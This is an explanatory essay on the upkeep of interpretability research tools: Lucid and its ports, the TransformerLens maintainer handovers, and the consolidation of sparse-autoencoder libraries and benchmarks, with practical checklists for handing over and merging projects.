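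Colab users could once switch a notebook back to TensorFlow 1 by adding a command. Google's *Release notes* (2025) date the end of that support to 11 August 2022, although a user in *MobileNet Colab Notebooks for TensorFlow 2* gives 1 August. A reply in *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab* recommended installing version 1.15 by hand. That worked until 6 December, when Google moved Colab to Python 3.8, for which it had never published a TensorFlow 1.15 package. A user in *installing tensorflow 1 x on google colab december 2022* found that the oldest version available was 2.2.0. Notebooks that had run without any setup now required a workaround or a machine with an old version of Python.

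The people who knew Lucid best had moved on by then. Olah had gone from Google to OpenAI, where the Clarity team used Lucid for Circuits, a series of articles that traced how image networks work neuron by neuron. The Transformer Circuits Thread dates the original series from March 2020 to April 2021. Lucid's last release, version 0.3.10, came out on 19 March 2021. Olah then continued this research at Anthropic on language models. Lucid was of little use there because it works by changing pixel values gradually, and words can't be changed in small steps.

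Other researchers kept using Lucid. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2021) describes copying each black-and-white image into three channels because Lucid accepted only three-channel input. The repository received its last push on 6 February 2023, and its owner archived it on 10 April 2024, three years after the last release. More than four years after that release, Ecosyste.ms' *lucid* page still showed 126 dependent repositories.

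### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI used Lucid to make every image in Microscope, a website it opened in April 2020. OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement describes a collection covering every significant layer and neuron of eight well-known vision models, though it later gives the number as nine. Producing such a collection could take hundreds of GPU hours. Each neuron had its own web address, so a researcher who claimed that a neuron detected cars could link to the evidence. The links also showed which model the claim was about, which mattered because five versions of one network, InceptionV1, were in circulation.

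It is unclear how long OpenAI will keep Microscope online. The company does not appear to have announced a closure, and its original post carries no closing notice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported that the site held millions of images under a Creative Commons license that allows reuse, so anyone whose paper links to a Microscope page can and should deposit the relevant images with the paper. The closest replacement seems to be the playground in Shin's *Feature Visualization*, a one-person project that covers more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1 but none of Microscope's other models.

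### Lucent

Lim Swee Kiat created the repository for Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, on 9 May 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* page. The first package followed 12 days later. According to piwheels' *torch-lucent* list, Lim published nine versions in just under a year, ending with 0.1.8 on 1 May 2021. Researchers were still using that version in 2023, when *Don't trust your eyes*, a paper on how feature visualizations can mislead, named it as the source of its images.

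Tom Lieberum later wrote documentation for Lucent and developed the code further. The documentation credits him, Lim and the original developers of Lucid, and describes the project as under active development, though parts of it are unfinished. Its Colab instructions install Lieberum's copy from GitHub, while those in Lim's README install the package from PyPI. Two people who report using "Lucent" may therefore have run different code.

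They may also have examined different networks. Lim's example loads an InceptionV1 supplied with Lucent and visualizes channel 476 of a layer called mixed4a. Lieberum's loads GoogLeNet, another name for the same design, from PyTorch's own collection and visualizes channel 476 of inception4a. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks of the same design to have the same detector at channel 476.

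According to a fork on GitHub, Lim's version of Lucent appears abandoned and no longer works in Colab because of newer releases of PyTorch and the image-processing library kornia. Lim's repository received a push on 21 March 2025, so "abandoned" may be too strong. But the newest package is still the one from 2021, so anyone who installs Lucent in the usual way gets code older than the versions of PyTorch that broke it.

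### Four ways to move the code

Lucid's users tried several ways to continue without TensorFlow 1. The effort estimates here are rough guesses for a library about Lucid's size.

| Approach | Effort | What can change without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mode: run the old code on the new framework's support for old functions | Days | Functions that behave differently under the new framework |
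| Port: translate the code, keeping its design | Weeks | Default settings, objectives and image transformations |
| Rewrite: build a new tool for the same method | Months | Almost anything, including which refinements the tool uses |
| Weights only: convert the model and study it with an existing tool | Days per model | Pixel range, color order and the names of layers |

TensorFlow 2 keeps many of the old functions in a compatibility module, and Google supplies a script that updates old code to use them. Such scripts handle most individual changes well. *Characterization and Automatic Update of Deprecated Machine-Learning API Usages* (2020) found that most changes to PyTorch and TensorFlow functions were renamings, and that nearly every outdated function had a single direct replacement. A fork of Lucid on GitHub, made after Colab dropped TensorFlow 1, runs on TensorFlow 2.

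Problems arise when functions keep their names but change their behavior. According to TensorFlow's guide, some old functions may not work correctly while the new behaviors are switched on. Guided backpropagation, an interpretability method, highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. It does this by replacing the normal rule for tracing influence backward through part of the network. In a thread called *how to apply guided backprop in tensorflow 2 0*, one user tried the TensorFlow 1 way of replacing the rule and concluded that the replacement had no effect in TensorFlow 2. If so, the program would draw a plausible picture using a different method from the one the user had chosen.

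Ports can also go wrong without users noticing. The developer of another Lucent fork on GitHub changed one of its default objectives to a dot product, which the fork's README describes as closer to the original Lucid. A dot product rewards an image for exciting a group of neurons strongly as well as in the right proportions, whereas some other measures depend only on the proportions. Lucent's users could have published images made with the previous objective, reasonably assuming that Lucid would have produced the same ones. *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid* describes a smaller PyTorch port that includes only one of Lucid's techniques for improving the images, random shifts. Leaving out the others is a sensible way to save effort, provided that users know about it.

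A rewrite can drop the old tool's limitations. tf-keras-vis, a visualization toolkit for TensorFlow 2, accepts inputs such as 3D images, so it would not need the copying trick that Lucid required. *Luna* is another package inspired by Lucid and built for TensorFlow 2, according to its GitHub page. Neither package comes with a guarantee that its results will match Lucid's, and users have no particular reason to expect them to.

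Converting only a model's weights preserves their values, but the model's behavior also depends on how its input images are prepared. Some networks expect pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Lucid's wiki page on GitHub, *Importing Models into Lucid*, asked users to state the range because it varied so widely. The documentation for OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained models, lists average pixel values to subtract for each model and assumes that the colors come in the order blue, green, red. If a conversion swaps red and blue, a neuron that detects red will appear to detect blue, but an accuracy test could miss the fault because the network may still recognize most objects.

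Compatibility mode or a frozen environment is enough for checking an old paper. Researchers testing published claims about particular neurons need the exact weights from the original study, whichever tool they use. A port is worthwhile when many people want the method in another framework and no existing tool provides it. Feature-visualization tools for PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 already exist, so anyone who still has a model in Lucid's format should probably convert the weights rather than port the library.

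### Testing a port

Comparing pictures from the old and new versions by eye doesn't work well for feature visualization, because each run starts from different noise and the person running it decides when to stop. *Don't trust your eyes* used 512 steps for most of its images but 32 or even 6 for a few, chosen by how the results looked, because there is no principled way to pick the number. A port needs numerical tests, and the old version has to be running somewhere to produce the reference values.

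1. Build a container with the old framework before changing anything, and check that it reproduces a published image.
2. Put ten ordinary photographs through the model in both versions and compare the activations at several layers. They should agree apart from rounding. A large difference usually points to the weights, the pixel range or the color order.
3. Choose one fixed image, turn off the random transformations, and compare the value of the objective and its gradient (the direction in which the program would change the image). This finds altered objectives. It also finds the guided backpropagation fault, which leaves every activation correct and affects only the gradient.
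4. Run both versions in full from several random starts, then measure how strongly all the finished images excite the neuron in the old model. The new images should do about as well as the old ones.
5. Publish the comparison with the port, including every default that differs on purpose.

This takes a few days. It is much harder to do later, because the old framework becomes more difficult to install every year.

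### Who maintains the port

The port made the tool easier to repair. PyTorch is still in use, so a broken copy of Lucent may need only small repairs, while the original Lucid needs a framework that Colab no longer offers. This benefit doesn't show in the package releases, where Lucent's last came only 43 days after Lucid's. But the port did not ease the shortage of maintainers. Lim controlled one version, Lieberum improved another, and the owners of the forks fixed faults in their own copies. Those fixes reach people who install the package only if somebody merges them into the main version and publishes a release.

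Corporate researchers at Google and OpenAI developed Lucid, so a thesis deadline or an expired grant can't explain its decline. Snyk's *lucid* page lists 40 contributors, but the README described the software as research code and "not an official Google product". When its main developers moved to other subjects, nobody else was responsible for maintaining it. The port moved maintenance from a group of volunteers with company salaries to one or two volunteers with no connection to the original project.

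Before writing much code, someone planning a port should look for a second person who can publish releases and has fixed at least one bug without help. If nobody is willing, it is better to port less. If the library only optimizes an image for a chosen neuron and is a few hundred lines long, a stranger could repair it in an afternoon after the next breaking change in PyTorch.

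## Handing a library over to a new maintainer

TransformerLens lost its founder to other work, much as Lucid lost its main developers, but it has changed maintainers three times since and people are still developing it. Two of the new maintainers published accounts of what they found and what they planned to do.

### How TransformerLens began

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. TransformerLens loads a model whose weights are public and lets a researcher save any of these activations, or change them while the model runs by attaching functions called hooks. Suppose a model answers "Mary" to one prompt and "Anne" to a similar one. The researcher can save an activation from the "Mary" run, insert it at the same place in the "Anne" run, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that activation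 probably carries information about the name.

At Anthropic, Neel Nanda had worked with Garçon, a tool for studying models' internals described by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In TransformerLens' README, he explains that he tried independent research after leaving the company and was frustrated that open-source software helped people use and train models but offered very little for studying their internals. In 2022 he wrote his own library, EasyTransformer, with an interface heavily inspired by Garçon. He later renamed it TransformerLens. According to the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, some breaking changes followed, so users of the old version had to adapt.

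Nanda now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, became one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, according to his profile on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. Manifund also lists $51,400 in donations to Bloom for his research, so he was apparently maintaining the library on the side. He then moved into research on sparse autoencoders and wrote a separate library for it. At the end of March 2024, he asked Bryce Meyer to become the primary maintainer of TransformerLens.

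### Meyer's first month

Meyer had been a software engineer for nearly 15 years and had become more involved in AI safety over the previous nine months. He started part-time at the beginning of April. A month later, he reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he and the contributors had dealt with every open pull request, many of which had waited a long time for a reply. They had merged about 30, from around 20 people. The library could now load newer models such as Mixtral and Llama 3.

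Merging so much so quickly is risky for someone new to the code. One of the additions, a class for working with sparse autoencoders, was removed just before the 2.0 release. But contributors who have waited months for an answer may not send a second pull request, and clearing the queue showed them that someone was maintaining the library.

Meyer also discovered that upgrades within version 1 could break users' code. While updating old demonstration notebooks to recent 1.x versions, he found several breaking changes, mostly values that earlier maintainers had renamed. Nobody had kept a full list, and he decided that compiling one wasn't worth the time. Instead he adopted semantic versioning and released version 2.0, which was otherwise very similar to the last 1.x version. From then on, a maintainer who renamed something had to keep the old name working until the next major version.

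One maintainer marked two features as deprecated and promised to remove them in 3.0. His successor did so two years later. A written policy helps in a handover because users can rely on it even after the person who made the promise has left.

One file, components.py, had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and contained 18 classes. Meyer gave each class its own file but kept the old import commands working, so users didn't have to change anything. He also had new work go into a development branch until a release was ready. Previously, merging a pull request into the main branch automatically updated the documentation, which then described functions that weren't yet in the released package. Lucid's wiki had the same problem.

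### Reimplementing every model

An early design decision created the most work in TransformerLens. The library's central class, HookedTransformer, contained its own version of a language model, so supporting a new architecture meant reimplementing that architecture's computation in HookedTransformer as well as converting its weights.

Any difference between a model in TransformerLens and the original was a possible bug, and there were many chances to introduce one. According to TransformerLens' *Releases* page, version 2.9.0 brought some models closer to their behavior in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most researchers treat as the reference. Version 2.15.1 corrected how the library handled the position of words in Llama models, according to another copy of the release notes. Researchers who used an affected model before such a fix were studying something slightly different from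 the model they named in their papers.

Meyer talked to about a dozen users in his first weeks, and missing models were one of their most common complaints. Many people also didn't know how to add a model. He listed three possible solutions: a general wrapper around Hugging Face's models, plugins that let people publish support for new models themselves, and a more modular way of configuring the existing class. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer, but the project eventually built the wrapper.

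The wrapper, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's own code. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, the attention part of the first layer is at `transformer.h.0.attn`, while in its Llama models it is at `model.layers.0.self_attn`. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that maps these locations to common names, in this case `blocks.0.attn`. The bridge then places hooks at the inputs and outputs of the named parts. The contributor still has to understand the architecture but no longer has to rebuild it.

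According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), version 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 with adapters for 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of 2.0. The adapters cover about 9,000 models, but many of these are variants of one another, and nobody has checked them all. Contributors have added some very large models to the list while noting that checking them will need bigger hardware.

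Wrapping also leaves much of the maintenance to Hugging Face's developers. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) reports that they support more than 400 architectures in about a million lines of Python. TransformerLens contributors still have to keep up with changes to that code. When version 5 of the Transformers library changed some functions and settings, they had to adapt both the bridge and the old class.

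The new design makes reimplementation faults less likely but does not rule them out, because the bridge still recalculates certain attention steps itself so that researchers can see inside them. In mid-2026, a contributor fixed a fault in which this recalculation ignored a setting for word positions, producing values that differed from the original by up to about 0.005.

### Paying for the bridge and finding Larson

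In 2025, Meyer asked for money to build the bridge. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* page lists $10,000 for two months of his work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. One supporter pointed out that more than 500 public repositories relied on the package, including some from the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

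Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page records a $13,000 grant from the budget Nanda distributes through the site. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and several of his projects would benefit from the bridge. The conflict seems harmless here, but the first money for a tool with hundreds of downstream projects came from its founder. Meyer later reported, without naming the source, that full-time development had funding until the end of the year, apparently 2025.

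The work took much longer than planned. The proposal's estimate for a beta version was two months. Meyer released a beta that he thought covered 90% of what people did with version 2, but he wanted to cover the rest before the official release. By the time 3.0 came out, he was no longer the primary maintainer.

Jonah Larson, a software engineer with ten years' experience, had worked with Meyer on other projects and heard about TransformerLens from him. He followed the work on 3.0 from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson says only that Meyer needed to step back. The timing matches the end of Meyer's funding, but that could be a coincidence. Larson doesn't say in his announcement who pays for his time.

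Larson therefore had several months of practice before taking over, whereas Meyer started within days of being asked. Larson inherited a half-finished redesign, but he could consult Meyer while finishing the release. Without that help, he might have had to either complete a design he only partly understood or abandon more than a year of work.

Both handovers also relied on personal contacts. Bloom asked someone he knew, and Meyer introduced a former colleague. Asking a contact is quick, and the outgoing maintainer already has some idea of how the other person works. But it wouldn't help a doctoral student who doesn't know any software engineers with time to spare.

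### What version 3.0 costs

The biggest change for users is in how the library treats a model's weights. HookedTransformer altered them during loading to make the model easier to analyze. One alteration concerned layer normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, multiplies each by a learned number and adds another learned number. If x is the rescaled activation, g and b are the learned numbers and W is the next layer's weights, then:

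W(g ∘ x + b) = (W diag(g))x + Wb

Here g ∘ x is the element-by-element product of g and x, and diag(g) is a matrix with g along its diagonal. HookedTransformer removed g and b from the normalization step, replaced the next layer's W with W diag(g), and added the constant Wb to that layer. The model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding, but a researcher who saves the activation between normalization and the next layer gets x from HookedTransformer and g ∘ x + b from the original model.

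TransformerBridge does not change the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. An old notebook moved to the bridge without that call may run normally but report different internal values. The new default is better for most new work because the results match the model that other people are using. Anyone migrating an old analysis should first reproduce one of its published numbers.

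The hook names also changed. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, although an alias layer in the code keeps the old names working. Larson expects to keep this layer throughout version 3, but he acknowledges that it takes work to maintain, and he may remove it in 4.0. Some loading options also disappeared, including the one for spreading a model across several graphics processors. Contributors added a way to do that on the bridge in the summer.

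HookedTransformer is deprecated, and the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. Until then, they have two systems to look after. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide asks anyone who changes a feature in one system to make the matching change in the other, because differences between them have been a steady source of bugs. The maintainers have switched off HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, which check its behavior from start to finish on full models, because the tests were interfering with each other on the automated testing service. Changes to the old class therefore go out "essentially untested at the acceptance level", according to the June 2026 version of the guide. People whose results depend on that class would be safer staying on an exact 2.x version if they don't need newer models.

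The project was active in the second half of 2026. An early September copy of the repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, includes changes from mid-August, and outside contributors were still revising their work in response to Larson's reviews. He plans to have Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft new adapters. The README names Meyer and Larson as maintainers, but the truck factor may be close to 1 if Larson does most of the reviewing.

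### A handover procedure

Littauer and colleagues wrote their ten tips in 2025, when political and financial changes were putting many researchers out of work at once. The 22 authors drew on experience and did not test whether projects that follow their advice last longer. Some tips are for projects with time to prepare, and others are for people who must leave quickly. The steps here combine that advice with what happened at TransformerLens, and they suit a maintainer who expects to leave in about six months.

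1. **Describe the job honestly.** Littauer and colleagues recommend a succession plan that covers what the new maintainer will have to learn, what they will be responsible for and how much work it is. Use records instead of memory for the workload. Piwheels lists 25 releases of TransformerLens between June 2024 and June 2025, so the job included publishing one about every two weeks. Count pull requests and issues for the last three months too, and be open about whether there is any money.

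2. **Ask someone who already contributes.** They know some of the code, and you have seen their work. If nobody suitable is available, ask colleagues for names and post a public request. Littauer and colleagues suggest offering something in return, such as a reference or co-authorship of a paper about the software.

3. **Settle who owns what.** A university may hold the copyright even if a student wrote all the code. Find out whether you need permission to share it, and get the answer in writing before you leave. If there seems to be no formal process, email someone in authority to say so, and copy the message to an account that you will keep. Then move the repository from any personal account to a team account. TransformerLens began under Nanda's own GitHub account and now belongs to an organization account, so its later maintainers did not need his login.

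4. **Share every credential.** Give at least two people full access to each item in the table below. Use email addresses that will still work after they change jobs.

| Access | What stops without it |
|---|---|
| Owner role in the GitHub organization | Adding maintainers and changing settings |
| Package index, such as PyPI | Publishing releases |
| Keys used by the automated tests | Testing models that require permission to download |
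| Documentation site and web addresses | Correcting instructions and keeping links alive |
| Chat workspace | Managing the place where users ask for help |
| Account that receives grants or donations | Paying anyone |

Small items are easy to miss in a handover. In 2026, TransformerLens' README still linked to the library's main demonstration through Nanda's personal website. The only reliable check is to have the new maintainer publish a release without using anyone else's account.

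5. **Get the tests into a known state.** Run the whole suite and write down why each failing or disabled test is in that condition. TransformerLens keeps such a list, with a note on when to switch each test back on. A project without tests should at least get a few examples with known inputs and outputs. Run some old notebooks as well, since that was how Meyer found the undocumented breaking changes.

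6. **Let the new maintainer write the instructions.** Littauer and colleagues doubt that asking everyone to document their work will succeed, because researchers would rather do research and tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A newcomer notices those gaps. Have them add a model or fix a bug, write down each step, and ask you to correct the result. This is especially important for scientific judgment. The TransformerLens guide, for example, explains how to tell a mistake from rounding when two versions of a model disagree. If the difference shrinks by a factor of about 100 million when both run at double precision, it was rounding. If it stays about the same size, it is a bug.

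7. **Overlap for at least three months.** In the first month, the new maintainer reviews pull requests and you make the final decision. In the second, they decide and you comment. In the third, they run a release while you answer questions only when asked. Agree on how long you will remain available afterwards. Try not to hand over in the middle of a redesign, but if you have to, allow more time and write down which alternatives you rejected and why.

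8. **Interview about a dozen users.** The new maintainer should do this, particularly if they are an engineer who does not use the tool for research. Good questions include which version people have installed, what broke the last time they upgraded, and which results they would no longer trust if a certain function changed. People who volunteer for a call tend to be enthusiasts. Include a few whose issues went unanswered and a few who have switched to another tool.

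9. **Announce the change with a short roadmap.** State who is responsible from which date and how to reach them. Meyer and Larson both divided their plans into the next month, the next three months and the next year, and labeled the middle part as a draft. That was wise, since Meyer put the problem of supporting more models in his one-year plan and the solution took about two. Begin with the waiting pull requests and leave large changes until after the interviews.

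When a maintainer has to leave within days, the first step is to add a second owner to the repository and the package index, because this is hard to do after the maintainer has gone. The next steps are to export the issues and discussions, which GitHub stores separately from the code, and to record a short video of the maintainer using the software. Littauer and colleagues prioritize explaining what a tool does and how to use it over documenting its internals, partly because AI assistants can now help newcomers navigate unfamiliar code.

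## Merging tools that do the same job

Finding new maintainers is harder when several libraries do the same job, because each needs its own. For example, from 2023 on, several groups of interpretability researchers wrote their own software for training and studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They have since combined some of this work by sharing files, benchmarks and a website, but most of the libraries remain separate.

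### Why so many groups wrote their own

An SAE takes a list of activations x from one place in a model, turns it into a longer list h in which most entries are zero, and tries to rebuild x from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes large entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and researchers hope it will match a recognizable concept, such as legal boilerplate.

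The calculation fits in a few lines of code, but supplying it with activations takes much more work. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that SAE researchers often use, each token (a word or part of one) produces 2,304 numbers at one layer. Storing these for 300 million tokens, at two bytes per number, takes about 1.4 terabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of activations for Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools.

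EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, designed its library sparsify to recalculate activations during training instead of storing them, which suits very large models. According to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this makes it slower to try different settings on the same data. A group with a small model and plenty of disk space would reasonably store the activations instead.

Researchers also have to look at what the SAE has learned. For each of perhaps 65,000 features, SAE-Vis, a library by Callum McDougall, produces a page called a dashboard that shows the passages of text that activate the feature most strongly.

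The groups also based their tools on different software and research. The library dictionary_learning gets its activations through the nnsight package. Marks and Mueller warned users in *dictionary learning* in March 2024 that nnsight might undergo breaking changes. Ecosyste.ms lists another library whose default settings follow a 2023 Anthropic paper. For a researcher planning one experiment, writing a training script was probably quicker than learning someone else's library.

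| Tool | What it does | Who runs it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Trains, loads and analyzes SAEs | Decode Research, mainly David Chanin | Active, on version 6 |
| dictionary_learning | Trains and evaluates SAEs | Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller | Separate; other groups extend it in forks |
| sparsify | Trains SAEs without storing activations | EleutherAI | Separate |
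| SAE-Vis | Draws feature dashboards | Callum McDougall | Separate; SAELens' README refers users to it |
| Neuronpedia | Hosts features for browsing, search and experiments | Johnny Lin and Decode Research | Active, now covering many other methods |
| SAEBench | Scores SAEs on a set of tests | Karvonen, Can Rager and others | The standard benchmark, with two discredited tests |

### How SAELens became the common library

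SAELens began in Joseph Bloom's personal GitHub account, when he and Chanin were its only named maintainers. A later README also lists Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong as maintainers, along with 58 contributors. By then the repository belonged to Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia.

Just before version 2.0 of TransformerLens, Meyer removed the library's new SAE class and directed users to SAELens, which now has its own class for inserting SAEs into a model. This was a good time to remove the code, because it was only weeks old and few people could have come to rely on it.

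Version 6 of SAELens broke a lot of existing code. According to the migration guide, the developers wanted to give each type of SAE its own class and settings, let users add new types, and separate SAE training from the code that handles language models. Separating the two made SAELens less dependent on TransformerLens. Researchers can now pass SAELens activations from Hugging Face's library, nnsight or any other PyTorch program.

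The work may not be evenly spread across the longer list of maintainers. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) described SAELens as "actively developed by David Chanin" and mentioned nobody else. An undated article on SAE training at Goodfire, an interpretability company, appears under the user name chanind-goodfire, which suggests that he may have taken a job there. It would be worth asking about this before starting a long project that depends on SAELens.

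### Sharing files, scores and a website

Libraries can keep separate training code and still let researchers exchange SAEs, as long as they save the SAEs in a file format that other software can read. SAELens stores an SAE's weights with a configuration file that records how the SAE was trained, and it can load any SAE saved this way on Hugging Face.

SAELens keeps the number of formats down by saving some types of SAE as another type, JumpReLU. A BatchTopK SAE fixes the average number of active features across a batch of inputs, so during training, the result for one input depends on the others in its batch. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, which compare each feature with a fixed threshold, so the result no longer depends on the rest of the batch. It also saves Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested sets of features,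 as JumpReLU. A tool that reads JumpReLU can therefore use SAEs from three training methods.

Someone has to write a loader to rename and rearrange the contents of SAEs from other libraries. Bloom and Chanin invite users to contribute their loaders to SAELens. A common format saves a lot of this work. Converting from each of six libraries to every other would take 30 converters, but converting all six into one shared format takes only six.

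SAEBench gave the field common tests. Before it, most developers of new SAEs reported how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues collected eight measures, including whether a few features are enough to recognize a concept and whether a language model can predict when a feature will activate. They trained more than 200 SAEs with code adapted from dictionary_learning. Bloom, Tigges and Lin helped build the benchmark's infrastructure, and the results are on Neuronpedia.

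Neuronpedia started in summer 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2, and for a while it was a game in which players explained neurons. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, credits Bloom with shifting its focus to supporting researchers in early 2024. By March 2025 it held more than 60 million features and similar units from 11 models. Each new collaboration added functions that other researchers could use, so a group with a new set of SAEs no longer had to build its own viewer.

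### What consolidation costs

The most obvious drawback is that SAELens and Neuronpedia now share an organization, some staff and a financial host. Lin wrote that Neuronpedia's collaborations "don't scale well" because they depended on its own engineers. That was one of his reasons for releasing the code and over 4 terabytes of data, which lets others run a copy if the main site closes. This is a good precaution, but someone would still have to pay for the servers and understand the code. A 2026 listing also placed Neuronpedia's repository under Lin's personal account, an arrangement SAELens no longer uses.

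Loaders need maintenance too. In September 2025, SAELens' developers fixed how version 6 converted TopK SAEs from earlier versions of the library, according to its release notes. Such mistakes are easy to miss. For example, some SAEs expect activations rescaled to a standard average size. If a loader omits the rescaling, the SAE still runs and returns features, but with the wrong strengths.

A flaw in a shared benchmark can mislead everyone who uses it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). Both are meant to measure whether a sparse autoencoder represents different concepts with different features, by switching off some features and checking what a classifier can no longer do.

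Chanin first scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. On one common setting of TPP, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. He then used artificial activations built from known features to include a perfect SAE in the comparison. On SCR, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the tests switched off 500 features, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training continued.

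These faults affect earlier conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues had found Matryoshka SAEs best on five of the eight measures at typical settings, and two of those five were SCR and TPP. But the audit also supports having a common benchmark, because if every group had used private tests, finding two bad ones would have corrected only one group's results.

New methods can also take longer to reach users. Another group worked in a fork of Marks and Mueller's library, so it didn't have to wait for approval to add crosscoders, which learn one set of features from several layers or models. A shared library has to fit each new design into its existing classes and file format. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaces ReLU and its usual alternatives with an adjustable function that has 20 extra parameters per SAE. A loader written only for the usual functions can't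 store those parameters.

SAELens reduces this problem by letting users write their own SAE classes and by accepting experimental ones with a warning. Its documentation calls Matching Pursuit SAEs a "research architecture" that most users should avoid. These SAEs choose features one at a time and can be 10 to 100 times slower. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) later supported this warning by showing that they can rebuild activations more accurately without learning the true features.

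Some duplication may also be worth keeping, because comparing independent programs that should agree is a powerful way to find errors, and a field with only one program can't do it. Neuronpedia moved several models to nnsight in January 2026, but by August it had its own replacement, interp-engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on one large model. Lin's team also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in several of those tools.

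### When researchers lose confidence in the method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once described its two main goals as scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority.

One experiment tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks absent from the detector's training data. It compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

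Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one task alone would not have changed the team's plans, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs even at jobs where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting flaws in a dataset. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still recommended them for exploring unexplained behavior in a model.

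The decision did not reduce the maintenance work. In December 2025 the same team released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs for every layer of ten models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority and offers the collection as a tool for the community. SAELens and Neuronpedia therefore had far more SAEs to support than before the decision. The 2026 posts in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* are mostly about newer methods, though they announced more SAEs in May and June.

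When a tool's method is in scientific dispute, its maintainers should at least say prominently what the method has failed at and which simpler method to try first, because many users, especially students, will take a well-kept library as a sign that its method works. The maintainers can't be expected to settle the dispute, and they don't owe anyone new features. SAELens already has such notices for individual types of SAE, with labels such as "legacy architecture". Its front page has no similar note comparing SAEs with linear probes, and adding one would take ten minutes.

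Labels need revising as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on SynthSAEBench's artificial data. The score measures how closely the learned features match the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Type | SAELens' label | Score with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Legacy | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | State of the art | 0.499 |
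| BatchTopK | State of the art | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | State of the art | 0.375 |

The type that SAELens advises most people against did best in one artificial test with one group's settings. The labels may still be right for real models, but this result is a reason to give each label a date and the evidence behind it.

Maintainers should also keep old work available to users. Papers from 2024 refer to features in particular SAEs, which readers need to be able to load. According to Google's *Gemma Scope* page, the original collection is still available alongside the new one. If SAE research declines further, SAELens's maintainers could reasonably stop adding training methods and maintain only the loaders, which would be much less work.

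### Joining an existing tool or starting another

AI systems have made it cheap to start a new tool. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) wrote that many interpretability tools take a few dollars and a good prompt to build, but that other people struggle to find them. Maintaining a tool for strangers takes far more than that, so whether to merge tools should depend mainly on who will do the maintenance.

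1. **Try the existing tool for two days.** Run your experiment in it and write down exactly what you can't do. "The code is confusing" is a reason to improve the documentation. "It stores activations, and mine would fill 200 terabytes" is a reason to use or build something else.

2. **Separate the parts.** You may need new training code but not a new file format, benchmark or viewer. Write only the missing part, and save its output in a form that the common tools can load.

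3. **Ask the maintainers before writing much.** Describe the change in a paragraph and ask whether they would accept it. Check how long recent contributions from outsiders waited for a review. If nobody answers within a month, a fork is reasonable.

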